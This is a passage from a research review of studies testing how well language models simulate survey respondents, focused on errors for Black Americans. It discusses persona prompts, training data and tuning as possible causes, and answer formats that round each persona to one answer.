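In the same survey, Morris asked whether the government should limit cities' power to pass restrictive zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Party affiliation is much less useful for predicting answers to this question. Among real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to leave them alone and 29% did not know. GPT-4o-mini got the more popular position wrong, with 59% for limiting the rules, 41% for leaving them alone and no "don't know" answers. Morris does not break these results down by race.

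#### Race and party together

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) is a much larger test that does separate race and party. It simulated the answers of 17,673 people to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The questions covered abortion, guns, health care, immigration, trade and the environment. The paper is an unfinished draft with several empty sections, but its tables are detailed.

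The table below gives their results for GPT-3.5. Each error is the absolute difference between the simulated and real percentages supporting a policy. The last column is taken from a column that the draft labels "majority" but does not define. Its values are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so it is most likely the share of the 30 issues on which the simulated majority took the same side as the real majority.

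| Group | Respondents | Median error (points) | Mean error (points) | Issues with the right majority, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 15.5 | 20.8 | 27 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 27 |
| Black independents | 514 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 25 |
| White independents | 3,803 | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 15 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 25 |

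GPT-3.5 had difficulty with Republicans of both races, but its errors were slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. Black Republicans were the rarest group in the table, with only 121 people, compared with more than 4,000 White Republicans. Chance differences matter more in a group that small, which should have made the errors for Black Republicans look larger. These figures do not support Shor and colleagues' argument that the models do substantially worse on less common kinds of people, such as Black Republicans.

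Rarity doesn't explain the other rows either. The model did slightly better on the 514 Black independents than on the 1,682 Black Democrats. Among Democrats, the median error was 6.4 points higher for Black respondents. A likely reason is that the model bases its answers for Democrats on White liberals, while Black Democrats are more often moderate or conservative. Shor and colleagues did not test this, and their errors are unsigned, so the table does not show whether the model placed Black Democrats too far left.

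The last column gives the rarity argument more support. GPT-3.5 picked the right majority on only 15 issues for Black Republicans, no better than chance, compared with 25 for White Republicans. But this measure also depends on how evenly each group is divided. Suppose 80% of White Republicans and 60% of Black Republicans support a policy, and the model underestimates both figures by 27 points, giving 53% and 33%. It would get the majority right for White Republicans but wrong for Black Republicans. Even so, the model would be unreliable for a campaign that only wants to know which side most Black Republicans are on.

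Weighted by the number of people in each party group, the mean errors in the table average 20.7 points for Black respondents and 20.6 for White respondents. The model did worse on Black Democrats than on White Democrats, but White respondents were far more likely to be Republicans, the group it simulated worst. An audit that compared only these averages would miss the difference among Democrats.

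Four of the 30 questions deal directly with the environment, asking about regulating carbon dioxide, raising fuel efficiency standards, requiring renewable energy and enforcing clean air and water laws. Results by race on these questions would link the political evidence to the climate studies, but the draft reports results by race and party only for all 30 questions combined. The large errors for Black Democrats could therefore come mainly from questions about abortion or immigration rather than the environment.

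#### Do newer models make the same errors?

Shor and colleagues give results for newer models by party but not by race. Of the three party groups, Republicans had the largest median error for every model except GPT-5 mini, which did slightly worse on independents. GPT-5 mini's median error was 11 points for Democrats and 19 for Republicans, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 20 and 33. Newer models were not consistently more accurate than GPT-3.5, whose median errors were 10 and 29 points.

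The draft also combines each person's answers into a single left-right position. Nearly all the models seem to have placed Democrats and Republicans further apart than they really are. For GPT-5 mini, the excess was 94%. The draft does not explain how Shor and colleagues calculated these percentages, so the direction of the error is more useful than its exact size.

In another test, race made almost no difference once the prompt included a person's ideology. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study to GPT-4o-mini. They described groups by race, gender and ideology, but not party, and tried two methods. In one, the model answered 20 times as a single member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each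 answer.

The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of comparisons, largely because the simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times. Gong and colleagues measured the errors with the earth mover's distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance averaged 0.090 for the direct estimates. Being non-white lowered it by 0.001, which was not statistically significant. Being conservative or very conservative raised it by about 0.015.

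The study divided people only into White and non-white, which limits its apparently encouraging result on race. The non-white category combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, so a model could be too liberal for one group and too conservative for another and still get the combined figure about right. The result also applies only to the direct estimates, not to simulated respondents. One point of agreement with Shor and colleagues is that both teams found their largest errors on the political right.

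The direction of errors on policy is clearer for the public as a whole than for Black Americans. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on topics including climate change, gun regulation and health insurance. The models leaned towards answers the researchers had classified as socially desirable, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. The researchers could identify a desirable answer for nine of the ten questions, and in each case it was also the more left-leaning one.

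Chapala and colleagues' method cannot show whether the lean is stronger for Black Americans, because they drew each trait in a persona independently. A Black persona was therefore as likely to be a Republican as any other, which produced far too many Black Republicans. This may distort a national total only slightly, but even a perfect model using these personas would give the wrong answer for Black Americans.

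### Verasight's stronger test in 2026

After its first test, Verasight added voting records, a question about tariffs and a newer model. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that these changes improved some estimates and worsened others. On 52 mostly non-political questions, GPT-5.2 was wrong by an average of 14.5 points.

The researchers then built what they considered the strongest version of the method. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. From these details, GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 political questions. The researchers weighted the results as a pollster would and compared them with real surveys.

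The average topline error was 6.6 points, but it varied widely by question. It was 1.8 points on which party's candidate people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections and 2.1 on approval of Trump. Two real polls of 1,000 people might differ by about as much. The error was larger on statehood for Washington, DC (8.8 points), a choice between tax cuts and social spending (11.0), and how much people had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela (12.8).

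Errors within racial groups were mostly in the high single digits. Errors within party groups were larger, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. These averages show the size of the errors but not their direction. Morris and colleagues do not give a signed error for Black respondents in the text, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 15-point overestimate of Trump disapproval has shrunk, disappeared or become an underestimate.

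Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the topline error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the average error by race stayed at around 7.5 points. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two-thirds. A simulation with thousands of Black respondents can therefore look much more precise than a poll with 100 Black respondents, even though it may be no more accurate than a simulation with 50.

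The most recent models still have this problem. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on polls from autumn 2026. For demographic and political subgroups, the best model working alone was as accurate as a random sample of 27 members of the group. On a question that splits a group 60 to 40, a sample of that size has a typical error of about 9 points.

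When Bang and colleagues gave the model the poll's overall result, its estimates became as accurate as polling 163 members of the group, up from 27. The model was evidently better at estimating how a group differs from the public than where the public stands. Both figures are averages over twenty subgroups in a weekly American poll, so they may be too high or too low for Black Americans. But if 27 is roughly right for them, the 100 or so Black respondents in an ordinary national poll are a better guide to Black opinion than the best model without the poll's overall result.

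### Direction of the errors, and where the evidence conflicts

For Black respondents as a group, the direction of the error is best established for presidential approval, where GPT-4o-mini made them more hostile to Trump than they were. Models similarly tend to overestimate Black respondents' climate concern relative to White respondents'. The error in simulated votes was small, and its direction is unknown. For feelings about parties and ideological groups, the direction depended on the person's party, with Democrats placed too far left and Republicans too far right. On policy, models' answers lean left for the public as a whole and exaggerate the distance between the parties. Both tendencies would push simulated Black Democrats to the left, but no figures by race show whether this happens.

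The studies disagree most sharply about partisans. GPT-3.5 made them too extreme on the feeling thermometers, and Shor and colleagues found that almost every model put the parties too far apart. Morris and colleagues found the reverse in 2026: simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough, and simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough. They were puzzled that the model did not also make Black voters less uniform than they are.

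The way Verasight built its simulated people may explain both findings. Their race came from census records, but the researchers predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. That would create too many people with mismatched traits, such as Democrats who voted for Trump. If GPT-5.4 gave those people moderate answers, Democrats as a group would look too moderate even if GPT-5.4 itself exaggerated the effect of party. Results for Black respondents would be less distorted, because the researchers did not have to predict race. Verasight could test this by running GPT-5.4 on real respondents with their actual party and vote, as it did with GPT-4o-mini in 2025.

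The studies also differ on whether race affects a model's errors once the model is given a person's politics. Shor and colleagues found noticeably larger errors for Black Democrats than for White Democrats, whereas Gong and colleagues found practically no difference between White and non-white groups of the same ideology. The models, methods and racial categories all differed, so each result could hold in its own setting. The finding about Black Democrats is more relevant here because it separates Black respondents from everyone else, but it comes from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

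## Possible causes in training data and later tuning

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, and errors about Black Americans could enter at either one. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in text that comes mostly from the internet. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. In the second stage, called alignment, developers tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

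Lee and colleagues suggest that training data caused the underestimate they found, while Kim and colleagues say their design cannot identify a cause. Both studies compared survey results with finished models' answers, and different faults in training can produce the same wrong answer. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that researchers explaining harm generally look no further than the dataset.

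### Too little text by Black authors

If the training text contains little by Black authors, a model has little to learn their opinions from. The best evidence on this comes from measurements of dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many but not all Black Americans use. Their classifier labeled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language in the general collections, and 0.0009% in one restricted to educational text.

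Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents from one collection, C4, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

Filtering makes the shortage worse. The creators of C4 used a list of blocked words to remove offensive pages. According to Deas and colleagues, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. They also tested 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Most of the filters were less likely to remove transcripts of ordinary conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but these transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than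 the filters.

None of this measures how much of the training text Black Americans wrote. The count would miss a column by a Black writer in mainstream English and include a company's advertisement that imitates Black slang. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by another native speaker. The companies behind GPT-4o and Llama-3 have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the count for the models used in most of the simulation studies.

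An early test found little sign that a shortage of text had made models worse at matching Black respondents. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models and compared the spread of answers with those of 60 demographic groups, scoring each match from 0 to 1 (identical). With no persona in the prompt, all four base models matched Black respondents slightly better than White ones. The largest base version of GPT-3 scored 0.796 for Black respondents and 0.784 for White respondents. When the researchers asked it to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each group, it scored 0.858 for Black respondents and 0.863 for White respondents.

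This is evidence against the idea that scarcity alone makes models worse at simulating Black opinion, but the measure is easy to score well on. Without personas, a model with 350 million parameters scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model can apparently do well by spreading probability across all the answers. The scores also measure only how far apart two sets of answers are, so a model could be too liberal for one group and too conservative for another and get the same score for both.

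*Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) offers some indirect support for the scarcity explanation. In the study, four models matched the health attitudes of internet users better than those of non-users, and matched countries where more people are online better than less connected ones. But well-connected countries differ from others in many ways, and the study did not examine race in the United States. The paper also dates its access to GPT-5 to May 2024, over a year before OpenAI released that model, so its details need some caution.

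### Why scarcity does not predict an underestimate

If a model has little information about Black Americans, the direction of its error depends on what it uses instead to produce an answer. It could use the national average, the answers of White respondents or a stereotype of Black Americans as uniformly liberal.

In the Brookings poll described earlier, using the national figure would underestimate the share of Black voters at least somewhat concerned about climate change by 9.6 points. A model that treated every Black voter as a committed liberal might make all of them concerned, which would overestimate the share by 12 points. In the Climate Advocacy Lab's survey, using White adults' answers would underestimate the share of Black adults who call climate change a major problem by 13 points.

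Using the national average as a fallback can overestimate Black Americans' concern as well as underestimate it. On the Brookings question about whether the government is doing too little, it would overestimate their concern by about 2 points. A model may also overestimate the national average, as Lee and colleagues' models did without climate covariates, and would then overestimate Black Americans' belief too.

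No single one of these patterns fits all the published results. Kim and colleagues' models exaggerated the gap in climate concern between Black and White respondents. Falling back on the national average or on White answers would have narrowed that gap, so a stereotype fits better, though it could be a stereotype about Democrats rather than Black Americans. When the persona gave only race, the error was lower for Black respondents than for White ones, which looks more like a fallback to the national average. Lee and colleagues' underestimate is consistent with falling back on either the national average or White answers.

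A model might also combine fallbacks, taking its overall level of Black concern from a stereotype and its gender gap from White respondents. This would produce the reversed gender gap among simulated Black respondents, with women more concerned than men. However, the climate survey shows the same gap among Hispanic respondents, so the gap could equally come from the population as a whole. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use questions on which White Americans differ clearly from the national average, then check which figure the simulated Black answers resemble.

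Broader tests also suggest that models do not use a single fallback. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that models come fairly close to the centre of human survey answers but rarely reproduce which groups answer alike and which differ. Differences between groups can be too small or too large, whereas they would always be too small if models gave every group the national average.

### Text about Black Americans rather than by them

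Adding more text by Black authors might not help if the text doesn't indicate who wrote it. A Black homeowner complaining online about flood insurance has no reason to mention race. The words "a Black person" are more likely to appear in discussions of Black people, and the writer may well not be Black. A model prompted to answer as a Black person could therefore reproduce what other people say about the group.

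This could cause errors in either direction. If outsiders think of Black Americans as reliably left-wing, simulated Black respondents will be too liberal. But they will show too little concern about the climate if outsiders assume that Black Americans have more pressing worries.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested the idea with 3,200 people recruited online. The study covered 16 identities, including Black and White people, Black and White women and men, three generations, and people with impaired vision. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered questions as themselves, and 100 people outside it answered as they imagined a member would. For example, a White participant might answer as a Black woman.

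The researchers then gave the same questions to Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling each model to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity living in America. They collected 100 answers per identity from each model. The questions covered life as a member of the group and political views, which for race meant views on health care and criminal justice. Both people and models gave free-form answers, which is unusual in a field that relies heavily on multiple choice.

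Wang and colleagues compared the answers by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar numbers. For every simulated answer, they found the closest answer from a member of the group and the closest from an outsider. If the outsiders' answers were consistently closer, the model was portraying the group as outsiders do. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, some based on shared words and some on a five-point rating of each answer.

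On the question about life in America, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The White persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, the persona with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary persona in 16. On political questions, the pattern held in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

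Wang and colleagues do not single out Black personas as misportrayed, so their study supports the general mechanism but only weakly supports applying it to Black Americans' political opinions. The strong result for White personas fits their explanation, because White Americans seldom mention being White and other people are more likely to bring it up.

#### Names instead of labels

Wang and colleagues found better evidence about Black personas when they replaced the label with a name. Authors' names often appear beside what they write, so a name might lead a model to draw on text by members of a group rather than text about them. The researchers chose two names for each combination of race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man and Emily Miller for a White woman.

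When prompts used names, all four models' answers for Black men and women were often closer to what Black participants had written, with exceptions such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White personas. This pattern is consistent with the label "Black" steering a model towards outsiders' descriptions.

However, the test changed the instructions as well as the label. Prompts with names told the model it was that person ("You are") and should speak exactly like them, while prompts with labels asked it to speak from a perspective. In a separate check on Black women personas, a similar change in wording altered GPT-3.5's answers but made little difference to GPT-4's. A name can also suggest a person's age or class, and two names per group are too few to rule out that influence. The test measured whose text the answers resembled, so it doesn't show whether names made simulated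 Black respondents more or less liberal.

#### Does predicting text cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem. When GPT-4's wording became as varied as people's, its answers were nonsense and still less varied in meaning.

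The paper attributes flattening to pretraining, arguing that it rewards a model for the most likely text and so discourages variety. That explanation is doubtful. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages continue with "worried" and 30% with "unworried", and the model gives "worried" a probability of q. The average penalty is

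−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If q, the probability the model gives the majority answer, is 0.70, the penalty is 0.61. If q is 0.99, the penalty more than doubles, to 1.39. The penalty is lowest when q matches the real split, so pretraining should preserve the variety in the text. It cannot restore variety that the text lacks. If outsiders all describe Black Americans in much the same way, a model that learned the text perfectly would still produce answers that vary too little.

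Wang and colleagues could not separate these possibilities because they did not test a base model. Even Wizard Vicuna had been trained further, on data from which its developers had removed moralising answers. Santurkar and colleagues did test base models, and found the least variety in a tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer even where real people were divided. Tuning is therefore a more likely cause of the most extreme lack of variety than one-sided text, though one-sided text may contribute.

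### Tuning on human preferences

In a common form of tuning, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, a reward model, which scores new answers. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the people making the choices share certain opinions, the language model's answers may come to reflect those opinions.

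Santurkar and colleagues found a shift of this kind in OpenAI's early models. The base version of GPT-3 matched very conservative Americans and liberals about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.774. The tuned text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, but the drop was much larger for very conservative Americans, to 0.661, than for liberals, to 0.721. The tuned OpenAI models also moved towards the views of richer and better-educated people. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning does not always cause this shift.

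A shift towards educated liberals would probably make simulated Black Americans too liberal and raise their belief in human-caused warming. But Santurkar and colleagues measured this shift without personas, and between the same two models, the overall match score fell only slightly more for Black respondents (0.095) than for White respondents (0.086).

Wang and colleagues compared human and model answers to political questions, rated from conservative to liberal. Wizard Vicuna exaggerated every group's liberalism more than the other models did, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned heavily, exaggerated it only a little. The models came from different developers and differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. The human participants also rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

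#### Reward models and African American Language

Tuning could also work against Black Americans by penalizing African American Language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known, then repeated the test with the prompts and answers machine-translated into African American Language. All 17 picked the better answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, and gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

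The preference was inconsistent on text written by people. When Mire and colleagues paired tweets and transcribed speech with versions in mainstream English, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain some of the original effect. However, this test was less realistic, because reward models normally score replies to prompts and the tweets and speech had no prompts.

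A bias against a dialect does not easily explain an error in a simulated poll, because a simulated respondent who answers "3" isn't using any dialect. Tuning might weaken the model's links to opinions that are common among people who write in African American Language, but this would not necessarily make the answers more liberal or more conservative. Mire and colleagues did not test opinions.

#### The same models before and after tuning

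The cleanest evidence on tuning comes from *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), which compares the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI.

In one study, each prompt gave a persona a single trait and said whether the person liked, disliked or was neutral about a group, and the model had to express that person's opinion of the group. The base models' answers agreed with the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the tuned models' answers. A third of the prompts described a dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models'. Tuning had made the models less likely to express hostility, even when the persona disliked the group.

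The other study compared the models' answers with human ones. The researchers created personas for 1,322 participants in an earlier survey and asked each of six models for four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. They dropped one model because it usually gave only one word. The tuned models gave more positive and less extreme descriptions than the base models. Tuning overcorrected for the base models' negativity and moved the descriptions further from the human answers in extremity. It did bring the models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups.

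Real respondents described Republicans more harshly than Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, and tuning greatly reduced it. If tuning had the same effect on questions about presidential approval, a tuned model would underestimate Black Americans' disapproval of Donald Trump. Morris instead found that GPT-4o-mini, also a tuned model, overestimated it by 15 points. The tasks are not equivalent, because choosing "disapprove" from a list does not require a model to write anything unpleasant. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that tuning always moves answers to the left.

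In their study with a human benchmark, Lyman and colleagues left race out of the personas, so the study gives no error estimate for Black respondents. It shows that tuning can substantially change simulated political attitudes, but not whether the change is larger for Black Americans.

The effect of tuning may also depend on how much the members of a group agree with each other. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, while tuned models are more accurate where there is a consensus. Tuned models would then be more accurate than base models on Black Americans' votes, but less accurate on questions such as whether the government is doing enough about climate change, on which Black voters are split almost evenly. *SimBench* shows this pattern across survey questions in general, not for Black respondents specifically.

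### An experiment that could identify the cause

To test whether missing text causes the errors, researchers would have to change the text and keep everything else the same. They could make three copies of one open base model. The first would get further pretraining on political and environmental writing by Black authors, in both African American Language and mainstream English. The second would get the same amount of writing on the same subjects by other authors, and the third would get no further pretraining. After identical tuning, all three would answer the same survey with the same personas.

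If scarcity is the problem, the signed error for Black respondents should shrink most in the first copy. The second copy is an essential control because any extra political text might change the answers. The Cooperative Election Study would be a suitable benchmark because it is large and covers many topics.

The same design could test the other explanations. Researchers could train another copy on the same writing by Black authors, with the author's race noted at the start of each document. If that copy did better than the one without notes, missing information about who wrote each text would be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues state that their claims do not cover models trained on text labelled this way. Running the survey before and after tuning would show how much error tuning adds or removes.

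Training one model on C4 and another on the version not filtered with the list of blocked words would be cheaper, but it would be a poor test. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list removed about 30 million documents, and only around 0.6% of them were in African American Language, so any difference between the models would mostly come from the other 99.4%.

Some researchers have tuned models on survey answers instead. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy for several groups that models usually represent poorly, including rural people, those aged 76 and over, and those on lower incomes. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits can vary across parts of a sample. These results show that a model can learn a group's answers from examples, but not that a lack of text by the group caused the original errors, because survey answers would also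 correct a stereotype or a bias from earlier tuning.

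## Possible causes in prompts and answer formats

Researchers who use a finished model cannot change its training, but they choose what goes into each persona and how to turn the model's output into an answer. These choices can cause errors in the simulated answers of Black respondents even when the model's estimates of Black opinion are accurate. They can also change the direction of an error, as Kim and colleagues found when they shortened their personas.

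### One answer per persona

Most simulations collect one answer from each simulated respondent. If that is always the most likely answer for the persona, a view held by most of a group will appear to be held by everyone in it.

Take an invented group of 100 Black personas, of whom 85 are Democrats and 15 are not. Among real people like them, 76% of the Democrats and 36% of the others disapprove of a president. The true number who disapprove is

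85 × 0.76 + 15 × 0.36 = 64.6 + 5.4 = 70

Even if the model's probabilities for Black Americans are exactly right, the simulation overstates disapproval by 15 points when it records only each person's most likely answer. That answer is "disapprove" for every Democrat and something else for everyone else, so the simulation reports 85% disapproval.

These totals match Verasight's simulated and real figures for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump, so this habit alone could produce an error of that size. The example doesn't show that the habit caused Verasight's error, because the split between Democrats and others is invented.

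How often a model departs from the likeliest answer depends on its temperature. If an answer has probability p and all the alternatives are treated as one, the chance of choosing it at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each answer as often as its probabilities imply. Many researchers set it lower to get more consistent replies. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used 0.3. At that setting, a 76% chance of disapproving becomes 98%, and a 36% chance becomes 13%. The invented group would then give these results on average:

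| How the model chooses each answer | Simulated disapproval | Signed error (points) | Simulated answers that match the real person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, temperature 1 | 70% | 0 | 62% |
| At random, temperature 0.3 | 85% | +15 | 73% |
| Always the likeliest | 85% | +15 | 74% |

The method that is accurate for the group as a whole matches the fewest individuals. A researcher who judges simulations by individual accuracy, as Lee and colleagues mainly did, would therefore prefer one that misrepresents the group.

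The same habit can also produce an underestimate. In a second invented example, 100 Black personas include covariates about global warming. For 80 of them the covariates suggest concern, and 95% of such people believe that warming is happening. The other 20 rarely discuss the subject and don't consider it important, but 60% of them believe it is happening. So 76 + 12 = 88 of the 100 believe it. A model that answers "yes" for the 80 and "no" for the 20 gives 80%, 8 points too low.

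This time the model must also be wrong about the 20, because "yes" is their most likely answer too. "No" might be the most likely answer for White respondents with the same covariates. If the model gave the 20 Black personas the White respondents' probability of "yes", say 45%, averaging its probabilities across all the personas would give 85%, an error of only 3 points. Choosing the most likely answer for each persona would increase the error to 8 points.

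Without the covariates, the model could not distinguish the 20 personas from the other 80. It would answer "yes" for all 100 and overestimate belief by 12 points. Adding accurate facts about each person would then change the error from +12 to −8 points. Lee and colleagues' results with and without covariates are consistent with this pattern. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether GPT-4 answered "no" too often for Black personas whose covariates suggested little concern.

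### Probabilities instead of single answers

A researcher can avoid the rounding by recording the probability the model gives to each option and averaging these probabilities across personas. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used this method in *Necessary for What?* to audit how models use people's demographic details, and they report a separate result for Black respondents.

The audit used 1,000 members of Pew's survey panel who had answered questions about the economy and inequality in September 2019. Each prompt contained a person's answers to eight other questions. One version of the prompt added 15 background facts, including race, religion and income but not party or ideology. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters assigned a probability to each possible answer to 63 questions. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary statistical model to other panel members' answers to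 each question and gave it the same information.

Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. In seven of the eleven models' simulations, the two groups were within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. The gap in the statistical model's predictions was 17 points. That model had the advantage of learning from real answers to the same question, but its result shows the prompts contained enough information to recover most of the gap. An error about either group could make the gap too small, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the models made Black respondents too conservative.

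The other comparisons, which covered traits such as age, religion and income, showed similar flattening. The typical model's differences between groups were about a fifth as large as the real ones. It reproduced 76% of the real differences in people's circumstances, such as whether they had savings or debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes.

Pew's own experiment had nearly the opposite result. Its researchers built "digital twins" of panel members from their profiles and earlier answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another chapter of the same study, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal.

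The answer format may explain much of the contrast. Pew drew one answer per twin, and Wang and colleagues note that this can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. Suppose a model gives Black personas a 60% chance of supporting a policy and White personas a 45% chance, when the real gap is 20 points. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 15 points, which is 5 points too small. Taking each persona's likeliest answer gives 100% support among Black personas and none among White ones, a gap of 100 points. The same model could therefore appear to understate the difference between the groups or greatly exaggerate it. The two studies also used different questions and models, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

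A researcher who stores the probabilities can calculate the results both ways from a single run. But averaging does not guarantee accuracy, and it makes little difference when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did. In the audit, the models' estimates for the whole sample were also poor. When the models were given only the eight earlier answers, 22% to 51% of their simulated responses would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution. Adding the background facts improved the typical model by less than one percentage point.

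Another option is to ask the model directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer. This worked better than repeated individual answers in Gong and colleagues' test. However, it doesn't simulate individuals, which a researcher needs to study how one person's opinions relate to each other.

### Party and the other traits in a persona

Shor and colleagues examined which persona traits drive the answers. For each policy question, they ran one regression on the real answers and another on the simulated ones, then compared the weights on party and other traits. They concluded that the models relied heavily on party for every issue, and they found much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately. The analysis pooled all respondents.

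Relying too heavily on party can produce an error for Black respondents without any mistake about race. Suppose a model makes every group of Democrats 10 points too left-wing on some policy and every group of Republicans 10 points too right-wing. With Pew's 2024 figures for Black voters (83% Democratic and 12% Republican, counting leaners), the error for them would be

0.83 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 7.1 points to the left

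In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the two errors would cancel out.

Leaving party out of the prompt is not an obvious solution, because the model would then have to infer a person's politics from traits such as race, religion and region, which could introduce a real error about race. Shor and colleagues also cite earlier research in which simulations became less accurate when party and ideology were left out.

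A test by Taday Morocho and colleagues suggests that a persona without political traits may contribute little. They gave two small open models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and compared the answers with those of real Americans. The personas listed up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The models also answered the same questions without a persona.

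Overall, the persona lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and raised Qwen3's from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would have achieved 27.3%. The results for Black and White respondents were:

| Model | Black respondents: no persona | Black respondents: persona | White respondents: no persona | White respondents: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 33.7% | 33.9% | 38.0% | 37.3% |
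| Qwen3-4B | 35.2% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 40.7% |

With or without a persona, both models were less accurate for the 206 Black respondents than for any of the other three ethnic groups reported. Random guessing would have matched slightly more of Black respondents' answers than White respondents' answers, so the questions were not harder to guess for Black respondents.

In tests by Taday Morocho and colleagues, adding a persona slightly improved exact accuracy for Black respondents on both models, though neither change was statistically significant, and narrowed the gap with White respondents by about a point. The paper warns that personas can redistribute errors in ways that harm underrepresented subgroups, but its figures do not show this for Black respondents. The largest changes tended to occur in very small groups, such as the four farm owners, for whom Qwen3's accuracy rose by 6 points.

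The accuracy measure also leaves out the direction of errors, so the test cannot show whether the persona made Black respondents' simulated opinions more liberal or more conservative.

### More facts about each person

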